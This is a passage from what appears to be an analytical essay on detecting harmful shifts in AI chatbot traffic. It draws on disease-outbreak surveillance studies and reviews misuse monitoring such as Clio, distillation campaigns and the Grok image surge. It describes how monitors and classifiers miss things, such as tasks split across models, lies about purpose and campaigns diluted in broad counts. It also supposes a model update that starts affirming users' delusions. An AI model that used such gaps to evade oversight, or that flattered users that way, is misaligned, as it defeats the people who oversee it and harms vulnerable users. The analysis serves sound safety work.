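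The system raised its first respiratory alert of the flu season on 25 December 2001, two weeks before laboratories recorded more positive flu tests and three weeks before a network of reporting doctors saw more flu-like illness. When the department later arranged the laboratory results by the date patients fell ill, the rise in positive tests coincided with the rise in emergency-room visits. The alert came first because emergency-room records reached the department sooner than test results did.

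The tests for local clusters did much worse. They raised 98 alerts, compared with about 29 expected by chance, and the department couldn't verify any alert as an outbreak. It tested few patients, so nobody knows how many of the alerts were real clusters that it failed to confirm.

### Following up the alerts

*Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*, by Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues, describes the work that one local alert could involve. On 16 March 2003, four days after the World Health Organization issued a global alert about the disease later named SARS, 23 patients with fever visited two hospitals in a mostly Asian part of New York, compared with about seven expected.

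A health department doctor tried to phone 16 of the patients and reached five, all of whom were recovering. One had gone to the emergency room because of news reports about SARS. Staff spent parts of two days at one of the hospitals, where they read 16 medical records and interviewed doctors and families. They found no sign of SARS and never learned what caused the cluster. The department was reassured mainly because the rise didn't continue. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues write that seeing a rise end is usually more reassuring than an immediate investigation, but waiting for that uses up the time an early alert is supposed to save.

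The department investigated more than 40 local alerts in 2002 and 2003 and could not conclusively trace any of them to an outbreak.

Confirming the cause of a citywide rise was also slow. On 16 and 17 February 2004, emergency rooms recorded 1,803 cases of vomiting (1,487 expected) and 942 of diarrhoea (729 expected). Most patients have gone home by the time of an alert, so the department sent collection kits for 20 children to five clinics. Ten children returned samples, and four of the five samples tested for viruses contained norovirus. The results arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alert. By then, outbreaks in schools and restaurants had suggested that norovirus was circulating.

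### Forty-nine outbreaks and no alerts

That episode comes from the most informative study of the system, *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues. They reviewed every alert for vomiting or diarrhoea from November 2001 to August 2004 and compared the alerts with the outbreaks of stomach illness that the department had investigated after reports from other sources.

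Of the 236 alerts, 98 were citywide, and 73 of those came during the yearly norovirus and rotavirus seasons. The department also believed that one rise in diarrhoea, after the blackout of August 2003, was real. It linked none of the other citywide alerts and none of the 138 local ones to an outbreak.

Over the same period the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness. The system detected none of them.

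| Why the system raised no alert | Outbreaks |
|---|---|
| Few or no patients went to an emergency room | 36 |
| Many patients were visitors who left the city before they fell ill | 2 |
| Patients went to hospitals outside the system | 3 |
| Patients arrived over several days or weeks | 3 |
| Hospital staff entered a group code, such as "school incident" | 2 |
| Some combination of the previous three reasons | 2 |
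| No reason given | 1 |

In about three quarters of the outbreaks, the data contained almost nothing to detect, so a better algorithm would not have helped. The other cases show how an outbreak can reach hospitals and still leave no visible trace in the counts.

Steiner-Sichel and colleagues investigated one missed outbreak in detail. In December 2002, a nursing home reported that 80 of its 320 residents had a stomach illness and that 15 of them had gone to one hospital in the surveillance system on 1 December. The investigators obtained records for 13 and found that four had arrived over the next two days. Of the nine who arrived on 1 December, two had come for fainting or a heart problem. The other seven had typical stomach symptoms, but hospital staff had copied the ambulance service's call types into the complaint field. The health department therefore received entries such as "sick",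 "unconscious" and "multiple casualty incident", and its software counted no stomach illness.

In another outbreak, 150 children at a school fell ill and 65 of them went to the same emergency room. A doctor there reported it that day. The hospital was not part of the system, so Balter and colleagues obtained its records and reran the daily tests with them included. On the first day, the test by home postcode found a significant cluster, with six cases of diarrhoea against an expected 0.2. But six extra cases was not unusual for the system's local alerts, and the department probably wouldn't have investigated. The test by hospital found 29 cases against an expected 16, which fell short of the threshold.

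The outbreak looked small because the software split the children's visits between "vomiting" and "diarrhoea" and tested the two separately. It also tested all ages together, which mixed the children's visits with adults'. When Balter and colleagues looked only at ages 5 to 17, they found significant clusters on both days.

### More sensitive tests raise more alarms

Balter and colleagues simulated one remedy, which was to run those extra tests every day for four age groups and three categories (vomiting, diarrhoea, and both together). This would have added 296 alerts a year to the roughly 86 the system had been raising, giving staff more than four times as many to check.

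Better statistics helped only a little. In 2017 the department published *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, a test of ten detection methods on real counts with artificial outbreaks added. With false alarms on 5% of days, the best citywide method detected 19% of the outbreaks, and the best method for local clusters detected 3%. Most of the added outbreaks were small, and the best citywide method caught 95% of the largest one-day spikes but only 30% of the smallest.

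The study also reports positive predictive values below 7% for every method, but its design made low values almost unavoidable. Each series covered two years and contained one artificial outbreak. A false alarm rate of 5% produces about 36 false alarms in 730 days, so even a method that always caught a one-day outbreak would have a positive predictive value of about 3%. Alerts caused by real outbreaks in the background data also counted as false.

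A system that monitors counts also has to detect an outbreak sooner than doctors do. Fricker (2011), in *Some methodological issues in biosurveillance*, simulated an emergency room that saw an average of 100 patients a day with flu-like symptoms, plus some who had been exposed to a biological weapon. A CUSUM monitored the total, with a false alarm every 30 days on average. If one exposed patient in 100 had symptoms that a doctor would recognise at once, the doctor had an even chance of detecting the attack before the CUSUM did. If one in 20 had such symptoms, the doctor was first at least 90% of the time. These results held whether the attack sent 10 or 50 extra patients a day.

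Fricker acknowledges that the simulation favours the doctors because it assumes they never miss an obvious case or wait for a test. It still explains why surveillance is useful only for a narrow range of outbreaks, those large enough to measurably raise a count but not so large or distinctive that someone notices them anyway.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008, counted internet searches instead of patients. According to *Social media*, a review of online outbreak surveillance, Google compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness and built its model from the 45 that matched best. Its estimates were available one to two weeks before the CDC's.

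*Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* reports that Google fitted the model to data from 2003 to 2007, and that its estimates for the 2007–08 season had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions. But an ordinary flu season is an easy test. Flu rises every winter, so a search can match it closely for several years only because that search also rises in winter. With 50 million searches to choose from, some such matches are likely.

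The first unusual event came in spring 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza started a pandemic. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google Flu Trends did not detect the first US wave. In September 2009 Google introduced a new version, which Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* as built with data from the start of the pandemic. It tracked the second wave better, but a monitor that needs data from a new event before it can detect that event does not give early warning.

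In the 2012–13 season, the model instead greatly overestimated flu-like illness in the United States and put the peak three weeks late. Google recalibrated it again for the following season and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

Researchers have proposed that the model overestimated flu because news coverage led people who weren't ill to search for it, and because the model couldn't distinguish searches about flu from searches about illnesses with similar symptoms. In both cases, Google could have counted every search correctly and still been wrong about flu, because the share of searchers who had it had changed. Recalibrating such a model corrects its estimates only until that share changes again.

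### The cost of false alarms

Marci Layton, an assistant commissioner in New York's health department, told CIDRAP News in *Syndromic surveillance* (2007) that in the system's early years, infectious disease specialists spent much of their time on alerts that turned out not to matter, while other work waited. For each false alarm, someone had to decide whether to track down patients, take their histories and collect samples.

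Departments adapted by doing less about each alert. Many waited a day or two to see whether the rise continued or appeared in other data. Balter and colleagues point out that waiting gives up the system's theoretical advantage of speed. Of the 236 alerts they reviewed, the department had documented its investigation of only 20.

Fricker cites case studies by Uscher-Pines and colleagues of health departments in eight states. The departments reported investigating fewer than 15% of alerts in depth, and fewer than half had a written procedure for responding to alerts. Many said they had acquired their systems for early warning, but none reported still using them for that purpose.

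These figures are consistent with alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alarms that are usually false, and with Shmueli's remark that most users had learned to ignore the alarms. They don't prove alert fatigue, because reading the list of patients and deciding to do nothing more can be a sensible response to a weak alert. A department could get used to responding this way and do the same when an alert matters, but none of these sources documents a case of this.

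Health departments kept using the systems. In a survey from 2007 and 2008 that Fricker also cites, 83% of the 52 state, territorial and local officials who responded said they were conducting this kind of surveillance, and two thirds thought they would probably expand it. The purpose changed from early detection to situational awareness, the field's term for following the size, location and spread of an outbreak that officials already know about.

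The response to an overdose outbreak in Connecticut in August 2018 is typical of the newer use. Jones, Soto and colleagues (2020) report in *Notes from the Field* that the state health department learned from the media that several people had collapsed in a city park after taking synthetic cannabinoids, manufactured drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis. The department then used emergency-room data to work out how large the outbreak was and keep local officials informed.

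The data can also help show that something has not happened on a large scale. *Evidence for Limited Early Spread of COVID-19 Within the United States* examined 14 counties with early cases caught in the community and found no substantial increase in emergency visits for COVID-like illness before 28 February 2020. This is good evidence against a large hidden wave, but it would have been misleading as reassurance. The virus was already spreading in some of those counties, and visit counts can stay flat during a small outbreak that is about to become a large one.

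### What the systems did well

New York officials did act on some of the citywide alerts. In November 2002, after repeated alerts for diarrhoea and vomiting, the department warned doctors, asked them to test more patients and repeated the usual advice to wash hands and keep sick people at home. Layton's department also used the data to track the ages and severity of flu cases in far more detail than before. Nobody has measured how much illness such warnings prevented, and Balter and colleagues call the benefit uncertain.

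The system also helped to find a problem unrelated to infection. In early 2014 the department wrote a new syndrome definition, a list of words for synthetic cannabinoids and their street names. That July, the count rose and doctors reported more cases. *Increase in Synthetic Cannabinoid-Related Emergency Department Visits Detected By Syndromic Surveillance* (Nolan, 2015) describes the check that followed. Patients' charts confirmed all ten visits that the system had identified, compared with six of the 13 that came from doctors and the poison control centre. Nolan calls this a confirmation of the syndrome's positive predictive value, which here means the share of labelled visits that were correct, not the share of alerts. The result shows that a narrow definition with distinctive words can produce a count with very few false positives.

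The department then used the data to choose where to act. *Novel use of syndromic surveillance* (Nolan, Ehntholt and colleagues, 2019) compared the ten days before each of three interventions in 2015 with the ten days after.

| Intervention | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to 34 shops in one area to stop selling the drugs | 33 | 22 |
| Removal of the drugs from four shops in one area | 40 | 24 |
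| Removal and inspections at more than 80 shops across the city | 330 | 232 |

The first drop could easily be chance, and the department had chosen areas with unusually many visits, where numbers tend to fall anyway. The citywide drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but there was no comparison group. The results are still encouraging, because the department based a decision on a count, and the same count then gave some indication of whether the decision had worked.

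Miami-Dade County found a way to detect clusters too small for any statistical alert. O'Connell, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance*, describe daily searches of emergency-room complaints for the names of specific diseases. From March to December 2008 the searches picked out 1,813 of 740,320 visits, or about six a day, and 58% of them were relevant. (One irrelevant match was a chicken bone in the throat, which came up in a search for chicken pox.)

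On the evening of 31 August, five patients arrived at one hospital within about two hours, all with complaints that mentioned meningococcemia, a dangerous bacterial infection of the blood. The county's ordinary monitor raised no alert, and the hospital didn't phone the health department immediately. The search allowed staff to give preventive treatment to 36 close contacts. It returned six matches a day, so someone could check every one without needing a baseline or alert threshold.

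### Reviews from 2024 to 2026

Recent reviews report better results than New York's, though partly because of how they measure success. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* (Adedire, Love and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 studies from ten countries.

| Could the system detect stomach infections earlier? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes | 16 |
| Yes, with limitations | 3 |
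| Only in combination with traditional surveillance | 1 |
| Unclear | 7 |
| No | 2 |

The seven unclear studies make up 24% of the total. The positive results are based on the opinions of each study's own authors, because the field has no objective measure of usefulness. One of the three studies classified as "yes, with limitations" is the New York review in which the system detected none of 49 outbreaks. A reader who saw only the totals would count it as support for early detection.

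Much of the better evidence is about seasonal waves. In one English study in the review, an alert went off when, for two weeks in a row, at least 4% of calls to a health line were about vomiting. This gave hospitals up to four weeks' notice of norovirus. Adedire and colleagues conclude that the systems probably work better for seasonal infections across a population than for localised outbreaks with few cases, which matches the findings from New York.

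In *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries*, Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues (2026) found only ten studies of data sources that don't require a visit to a doctor, such as medicine sales, health-line calls and school absences. Eight used only past data. Most of the studies reported earlier detection, but none reported a positive predictive value, so the reader can't tell what share of the alarms were false. Only one study, from Japan, reported any public health response. Officials there made 70 calls to schools and nurseries about stomach illness and believed they had prevented 67 outbreaks, but nobody can know how many of those would have happened without the calls.

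Performance also varies widely between diseases. One system in a comparison by Getsova and Rangelova detected every seasonal flu outbreak but no seasonal outbreaks of adenovirus, which also causes respiratory infections. Data quality limits even well-designed systems. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* (Baum, Dörre and colleagues, 2025) tested a new German syndrome definition, but only seven of 43 emergency departments had sent consistent enough data to include. In those seven, the counts followed the trend in laboratory reports well.

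### Which lessons apply to AI inputs

An operator that counts concepts would have the same statistical problems as New York. A small campaign of fake reviews could go unnoticed in a broad count of marketing requests, much as the sick schoolchildren went unnoticed in counts of patients of all ages. The campaign would be even harder to detect if the labeller split it between "marketing" and "creative writing". Narrower concepts would make it easier to detect, but the operator would have more counts to test and more false alarms to check.

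Concept counts can fail in much the same way as Google Flu Trends, because they also measure what people type but not why. After a news report about a poisoning, a count of questions about toxins could be accurate and still be a poor measure of danger.

Other failures had medical causes. Most of the 49 outbreaks went undetected because people with an upset stomach tend to stay at home. A chatbot's operator receives every message its users send, but learns nothing about people who use a different service. The nursing-home outbreak disappeared from the data because a few words on a hospital form were wrong. A language model that reads a whole conversation has much more information, but it also makes errors.

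The surveillance system would have had difficulty detecting the school outbreak first, because a doctor had examined the children and telephoned the health department the same day. No professional examines each conversation with a chatbot, and reports of harm can take months to appear, as they did for self-driving cars. A monitor too slow to help a health department might therefore still be the first to detect a problem with an AI system.

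The successes with seasonal waves may carry over less well to AI monitoring. Flu and norovirus return every year, so officials know what a wave looks like, laboratories can identify the virus, and public advice is ready. A new kind of misuse may have no earlier wave to compare it with. The synthetic-cannabinoid count in New York and the disease-name searches in Miami are closer models for an AI operator because they didn't depend on a seasonal pattern. In both places, staff chose the words to look for in advance, then checked the individual records behind the count.

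## Which safety-relevant shifts concept counts can reveal

The argument for early warning assumes that harmful changes leave a trace in the inputs before or while the harm occurs, and that this trace is visible at the level of concepts. Both assumptions hold for some kinds of change and fail for others. The table lists five kinds.

| Change | What would move in the counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinated campaign across many accounts | A narrow concept, or a cluster of similar requests | While the campaign is running |
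| A new group of users or a new high-stakes use | The concepts that the new users bring | As they arrive |
| The launch of a new capability | Concepts tied to it, starting near zero | Within hours or days |
| A single catastrophic request | One count, by one | With the request |
| A model that behaves differently on the same inputs | Nothing at first | Only if users react |

### Coordinated campaigns

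Someone who runs a campaign through hundreds of accounts can keep every conversation harmless, but the campaign still shows up in the number of similar conversations, which clustering is good at finding. In late September 2024, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. The accounts asked Claude for keywords on the same topic, and no individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

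Tamkin and colleagues describe two other kinds of abuse found with Clio. In one large cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In another case, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. A search for fixed strings would have missed several of these attempts because of their formats.

The searches were safety runs, which drop Clio's size limits and skip the step that removes clusters containing private details. Authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a cluster alone, and staff investigate before they remove anyone. An outside overseer who noticed a large cluster in the ordinary output could not check which accounts produced it.

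These cases show that clustering can find campaigns, but they provide little evidence of how reliably it does so. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, or how long each campaign had been running when they found it. They also describe only the campaigns that Clio caught, whereas New York's health department could work out what its system had missed because doctors and schools reported outbreaks separately.

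Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they wanted as training data for their own models. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send that once, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. (Anthropic calls the copying a danger to national security. It also competes with these companies, but the case is useful evidence about detection either way.)

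A broad concept count might have missed even a campaign of this size. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges, aimed at coding and using software tools. If these had arrived evenly over 100 days at a service that already received 3 million coding requests a day, they would have added about 130,000 a day. That is an increase of about 4%, which an ordinary weekly cycle could easily hide.

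A narrower concept would work much better. In some of its prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Few ordinary users are likely to want that, so a few thousand such requests would stand out. But someone would first have to add the concept to the list or find it by clustering.

An operator could also count how many accounts send nearly identical prompts, though a class of students pasting in the same assignment would look much like a coordinated campaign. Anthropic settled such questions with other evidence, including internet addresses, shared payment methods and request details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For such campaigns, this evidence comes fairly close to the laboratory test that AI monitoring otherwise lacks.

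Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so in that case the trace came before much of the harm. But when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A baseline taken from the new model's first week would therefore have included the campaign.

### New users and new stakes

Suppose a chatbot designed for students becomes popular with people who look after elderly parents. The count of questions about medicine doses would rise as soon as these carers arrived, probably long before anyone reported a mistake. But the operator couldn't tell from the count whether the chatbot was answering those questions well enough.

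Elections bring new high-stakes uses on a known date. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio before the 2024 US elections to look for unanticipated harms. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led Anthropic to do further runs, have staff read some conversations and, in some cases, remove accounts. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. The runs therefore helped enforce existing rules, but the paper gives no example of a new type of election harm.

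The most direct evidence on whether new users get worse answers comes from *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). Its framework, LENS, uses English prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models through WildChat between April 2023 and May 2024. Seegmiller and Preum divided the prompts separately by time (twelve periods), user group (eight groups, based on when people first appeared and how much they used the service) and region (nine regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo).

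Each test simulates a company that trained a model on one set of prompts and then received prompts from another. Seegmiller and Preum trained one copy of a small language model on the first set and a second copy, the "oracle", on data that included the second set or was drawn from it. Both copies answered 100 new prompts from the second set, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the oracle won. Using three base models and 27 original training sets, they trained 81 models, not counting the oracles, and tested them in 192 settings.

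The average loss rate was 73%. This rate is based only on which answer GPT-4o preferred, not by how much, so it does not measure how much ability the models lost. It also differed greatly between the kinds of shift.

| Shift between | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Groups of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

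The similarity score, MAUVE, compares the embeddings of two sets of texts and is close to 1 when the sets are alike. Random samples of the same prompts scored 0.96.

The first row is the most relevant to an operator watching one service over time, and it shows a modest effect. The model with older training data lost about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties, and it tended to lose more often as that data got older. The result differs from those in the other rows partly because the two models in a test over time shared many months of training data, while the models in the other tests came from separate groups or regions.

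The second and third rows are harder to explain. Prompts from different groups of users were far more alike than prompts from different regions, yet the loss rates were almost the same. Either a small difference is enough to produce nearly the full loss, or something else in the training or judging favoured the oracle. Either way, the amount of drift predicted the loss of quality poorly across these three kinds of shift.

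Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to find out what had changed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to set more rules about format. One from the ninth period told the model to act as a prompt generator for an image program and follow a fixed structure. Heavy users of the service often reused the same template. An operator could easily count either property, but neither seems dangerous.

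An answer can be worse without being more dangerous. GPT-4o might rate one birthday poem above another when both are harmless, and if a user asks for a convincing phishing email, the answer that follows the instructions better may be the more harmful one. The tested models were also small and specially trained on at most a few tens of thousands of prompts per setting, so a leading general-purpose model may lose less quality when its users change. LENS is a good reason to re-test answers when new users arrive, but it doesn't show that those users are at risk.

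### New capabilities

A new capability has no past traffic to compare against, so nearly any use of it is a change. The operator has to find out what people are using it for, rather than whether they are using it more.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude pick out conversations where it was doing this, then clustered them to look for harms that pre-release tests had missed. The safety team used the results to adjust its protections and act against accounts. The paper doesn't describe the harms.

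*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a second monitor that Anthropic used for the same capability and explains why ordinary classifiers were not enough. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page could be testing the page or running a click farm, which fakes clicks to defraud advertisers. A classifier that examines one interaction at a time can't tell the difference. It also tends to recognise only the harms its designers trained it to find.

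Their monitor first uses a language model to summarise each request and Claude's response in a few hundred tokens. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, describes the overall pattern and assigns a level of harm. People review the worrying cases and can open the interactions that the summary cites. When staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether there was harm.

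The monitor had instructions to flag a list of possible harms and anything else that was overtly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. Apart from activity by known testers, though, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had seen was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They measured how often the monitor's harm levels matched human judgment but did not publish the figures.

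Misuse of a capability can also grow extremely fast once people learn about it. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that he had made with Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. Users then flooded Grok's public account on X, xAI's social network, with requests to undress people in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

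Almost any monitor would raise an alert at such a jump, but an increase in images could just mean that a feature had become popular, so the operator would also need to count sexualised images or requests. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, put the share at 65%, but that included men and children. The two estimates differ by more than a million images, so an operator would have to keep its definition fixed to compare one day with the next.

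These figures count outputs, but the requests must have risen at about the same time, and they were easy to recognise. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) collected 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January, and more than half contained similar or repeated wording, according to its *Grok'd*. CIR found the requests by keyword search, which probably exaggerates how repetitive they were. But AI Forensics, another research group, also found that "her", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were common in image requests.

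It is less clear that a count could have given warning before the surge. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that such requests had been increasing since late December, so a count could have given a few days' warning at most. Because Grok posted the images publicly, victims and regulators soon noticed them without any monitor. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January and said the following week that it would stop Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

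The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual images. Counting requests would be more useful there, because outsiders can't see what users are making.

### A single catastrophic request

The first premise holds for a single catastrophic request, because the request is itself an input and usually arrives before the harm. The second premise fails because the request adds only one to the count. Suppose a chatbot receives an average of three requests a week for help making a nerve agent, and this week it receives four, one of them from someone who has a laboratory. If the requests are independent, chance alone produces four or more in about 35% of weeks, so nobody could tell from the count that one of this week's requests was dangerous.

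A single request does stand out if the usual number is zero. But an operator who responds to every such request is filtering individual requests, and would do better to run the filter before the chatbot answers than to read a count the next morning. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio could miss single cases, as well as someone who spreads a harmful task over several requests to different models or lies about its purpose.

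Single requests therefore need classifiers that judge each conversation, and Clio's clusters can help check those classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5. For each cluster, they compared the average rating with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other.

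The disagreements are more informative than the correlation. The classifiers often flagged people asking for advice on their own CVs, probably because the documents were full of personal details. They also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

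Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's scores as the truth for this comparison, but the scores came from a model released in June 2024, so some of the disagreements may be the model's mistakes. Users also didn't necessarily get what they wanted when the classifiers missed a request, because Claude may have refused. But the comparison showed that an operator who used the flags as a concept count would have missed an increase in translations, however fast it was.

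This check works only for kinds of misuse that are common enough to form a cluster. To find out whether a classifier would catch requests that almost nobody sends, an operator has to write such requests and run the classifier on them.

### When the model changes and the inputs do not

Suppose an operator updates its chatbot, and the new version starts agreeing with users' delusions. People open conversations with the same kinds of messages as before, so every concept count for those messages stays the same. The first premise fails because the change does not appear in the inputs.

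Concept shift creates the same problem when the right answers change while the model stays the same, as with the question about Messi's club. In both cases the model makes more mistakes even though the distribution of inputs, P(X), is unchanged. Song's result about summaries then applies to the inputs themselves, so a monitor that receives only inputs, without the correct answers, can detect the change no more often than it raises false alarms. A better algorithm or a longer list of concepts can't change this limit.

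*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the limit with models that predict a category from a row of data, such as whether a bank customer will default. Its detector, CALD, doesn't need correct answers for the new rows. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new rows while still getting a small set of old rows right. These aims conflict when the new rows resemble the old ones. Otherwise the model can achieve both, so CALD raises an alert when the error on the old rows is low.

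Nguyen and colleagues produced a pure concept shift in ten datasets by swapping the correct labels around and leaving the rows unchanged. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. They then measured how well CALD distinguished shifted batches from unshifted ones, using the probability that it gives a random shifted batch a higher drift score than a random unshifted one. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows three of the ten datasets.

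| Dataset | Accuracy lost, in points | Score with no shift | Score with concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census records) | 65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 98 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Covertype (forest types) | 87 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

On nine of the ten datasets, the score stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. Covertype was the exception only because the way the researchers sampled its rows also changed the inputs slightly, and CALD detected that change. The experiment is artificial, since labels rarely swap overnight, and the mathematics guarantees roughly this result. It is still useful because it shows that a model can go from mostly right to almost always wrong while a detector that is good at other shifts scores about the same as it would with no shift.

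By contrast, when Nguyen and colleagues changed how common each category was (label shift), CALD scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven of the ten datasets, because changing the mix of labels also changed the mix of rows. It missed the shift on two datasets where rows from different categories look much alike. The bank chatbot's wave of scams would also show in the counts, because it would change the mix of inputs.

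A monitor without access to correct answers can also raise false alarms, because inputs can change a lot without doing any harm. In another test on the census records, the new people were easier to predict, and accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Twelve of the 15 rival detectors still raised an alert almost every time. CALD raised no alert there but raised false alarms on several other harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that some such errors are unavoidable, because accuracy depends on whether more inputs fall where the model makes mistakes, and unlabelled inputs don't reveal where that is.

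Concept counts on users' messages can partly reveal changes in a chatbot's behaviour, because a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply. If an update makes the chatbot worse at code, more users will write that the code didn't work, and a count of such complaints could rise within hours. This works only when users notice the problem and stay to complain, and a user whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed may well thank it instead.

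### Inputs against outputs

An operator can look for changes in the model by monitoring what it does. Concepts such as "gives a specific medicine dose" or "agrees that the user is being followed" can be counted in replies as easily as in requests. The University of California hospital study similarly monitored an AI scribe's drafts and the doctors' edits to them. For a model that acts on its own, the operator can also count actions, such as purchases or file deletions.

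Outputs are also closer to the harm than inputs are. A rise in requests for phishing emails is not very alarming if the chatbot refuses them all, but an input monitor counts refused and fulfilled requests the same way. Sumers and colleagues found that Claude regularly refused tasks that broke Anthropic's rules. Their monitor reads both sides of the interaction and records any effect on the real world.

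Even a crude measure of the model's behaviour can make alerts more accurate. In a further test, Nguyen and colleagues had their detector raise an alert only if the model had also become less confident in its predictions. On harmless shifts, the detector raised no alert 83% of the time on average, up from 50%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. Under this rule, however, an overconfident model could suppress real alerts.

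Inputs are worth monitoring because they can change before outputs do, and in larger numbers. Suppose a chatbot receives 2,000 requests a week for phishing emails and wrongly fulfils 1% of them, writing 20 emails. If requests then rise by a tenth, to 2,200, the increase is about 4.5 times the standard deviation of the weekly count, assuming the requests are independent, and an overseer would notice it. The number of phishing emails written would rise from 20 to 22, which is less than half a standard deviation. By monitoring requests, the overseer would see growing interest while the chatbot was still refusing nearly everyone, and before anyone found a way around its refusals.

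Counting both inputs and outputs also helps identify the cause of a change. If the chatbot writes 40 phishing emails a week next month instead of 20, a count of outputs alone can't distinguish between two very different explanations.

| | Requests a week | Share fulfilled | Phishing emails a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| More people ask | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| The model refuses less | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

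In the case in the second row, the operator should find out who the new users are. In the case in the third row, it should examine the last update to the model. An input monitor alone would miss this third case.

Monitoring outputs also has gaps. The labeller can mislabel replies as well as requests, and one that shares the model's blind spots may label a bad answer as good. Whether a reply did harm also depends on what the user did with it. Tamkin and colleagues point out that Clio covers only what happens within conversations, and the same is true of any monitor that reads chatbot traffic, whether it counts requests or replies.

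## From an alert to a decision

The fourth premise of the case for early warning is that someone can act on the alert. Whether they can depends partly on what the alert contains and who receives it. An alert is actionable if it meets four conditions:

- It names what changed, for whom and by how much.
- It arrives before the decision it should inform.
- It has an owner, meaning a named person who must respond.
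- The owner has a set of possible responses and the authority to choose one.

An alert that reads "Requests for medicine doses have doubled since Tuesday, mostly from new accounts" meets the first condition, while "The divergence is 0.31" does not. Staff at the San Francisco hospital found concept alerts easier to act on for much the same reason.

The second condition depends on the decision. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a monitor for AI tools that detect brain bleeds. It shows doctors how uncertain the tool's prediction is at the point of care, while they can still take a second look. Alerts about input drift usually inform slower decisions, such as whether to offer a new feature to all users. If the feature goes to everyone on Monday, an alert on Tuesday is too late to inform that decision, however quickly the monitor detected the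 change.

An alert can meet all four conditions and still be wrong too often to be useful. *AI Monitoring*, from the healthcare improvement organisation IHI, describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed its main accuracy test, which measured how well it ranked patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return, which can cause alert fatigue.

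### One alert, day by day

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, and 2,000 of them ask what dose of a medicine to take or give. The operator has set the alert threshold for this concept at twice its baseline to keep false alarms rare. On a Tuesday, a popular television programme for people who look after elderly parents recommends the chatbot. The monitor counts 4,000 dose requests on Friday and raises an alert on Saturday morning, four days after the broadcast.

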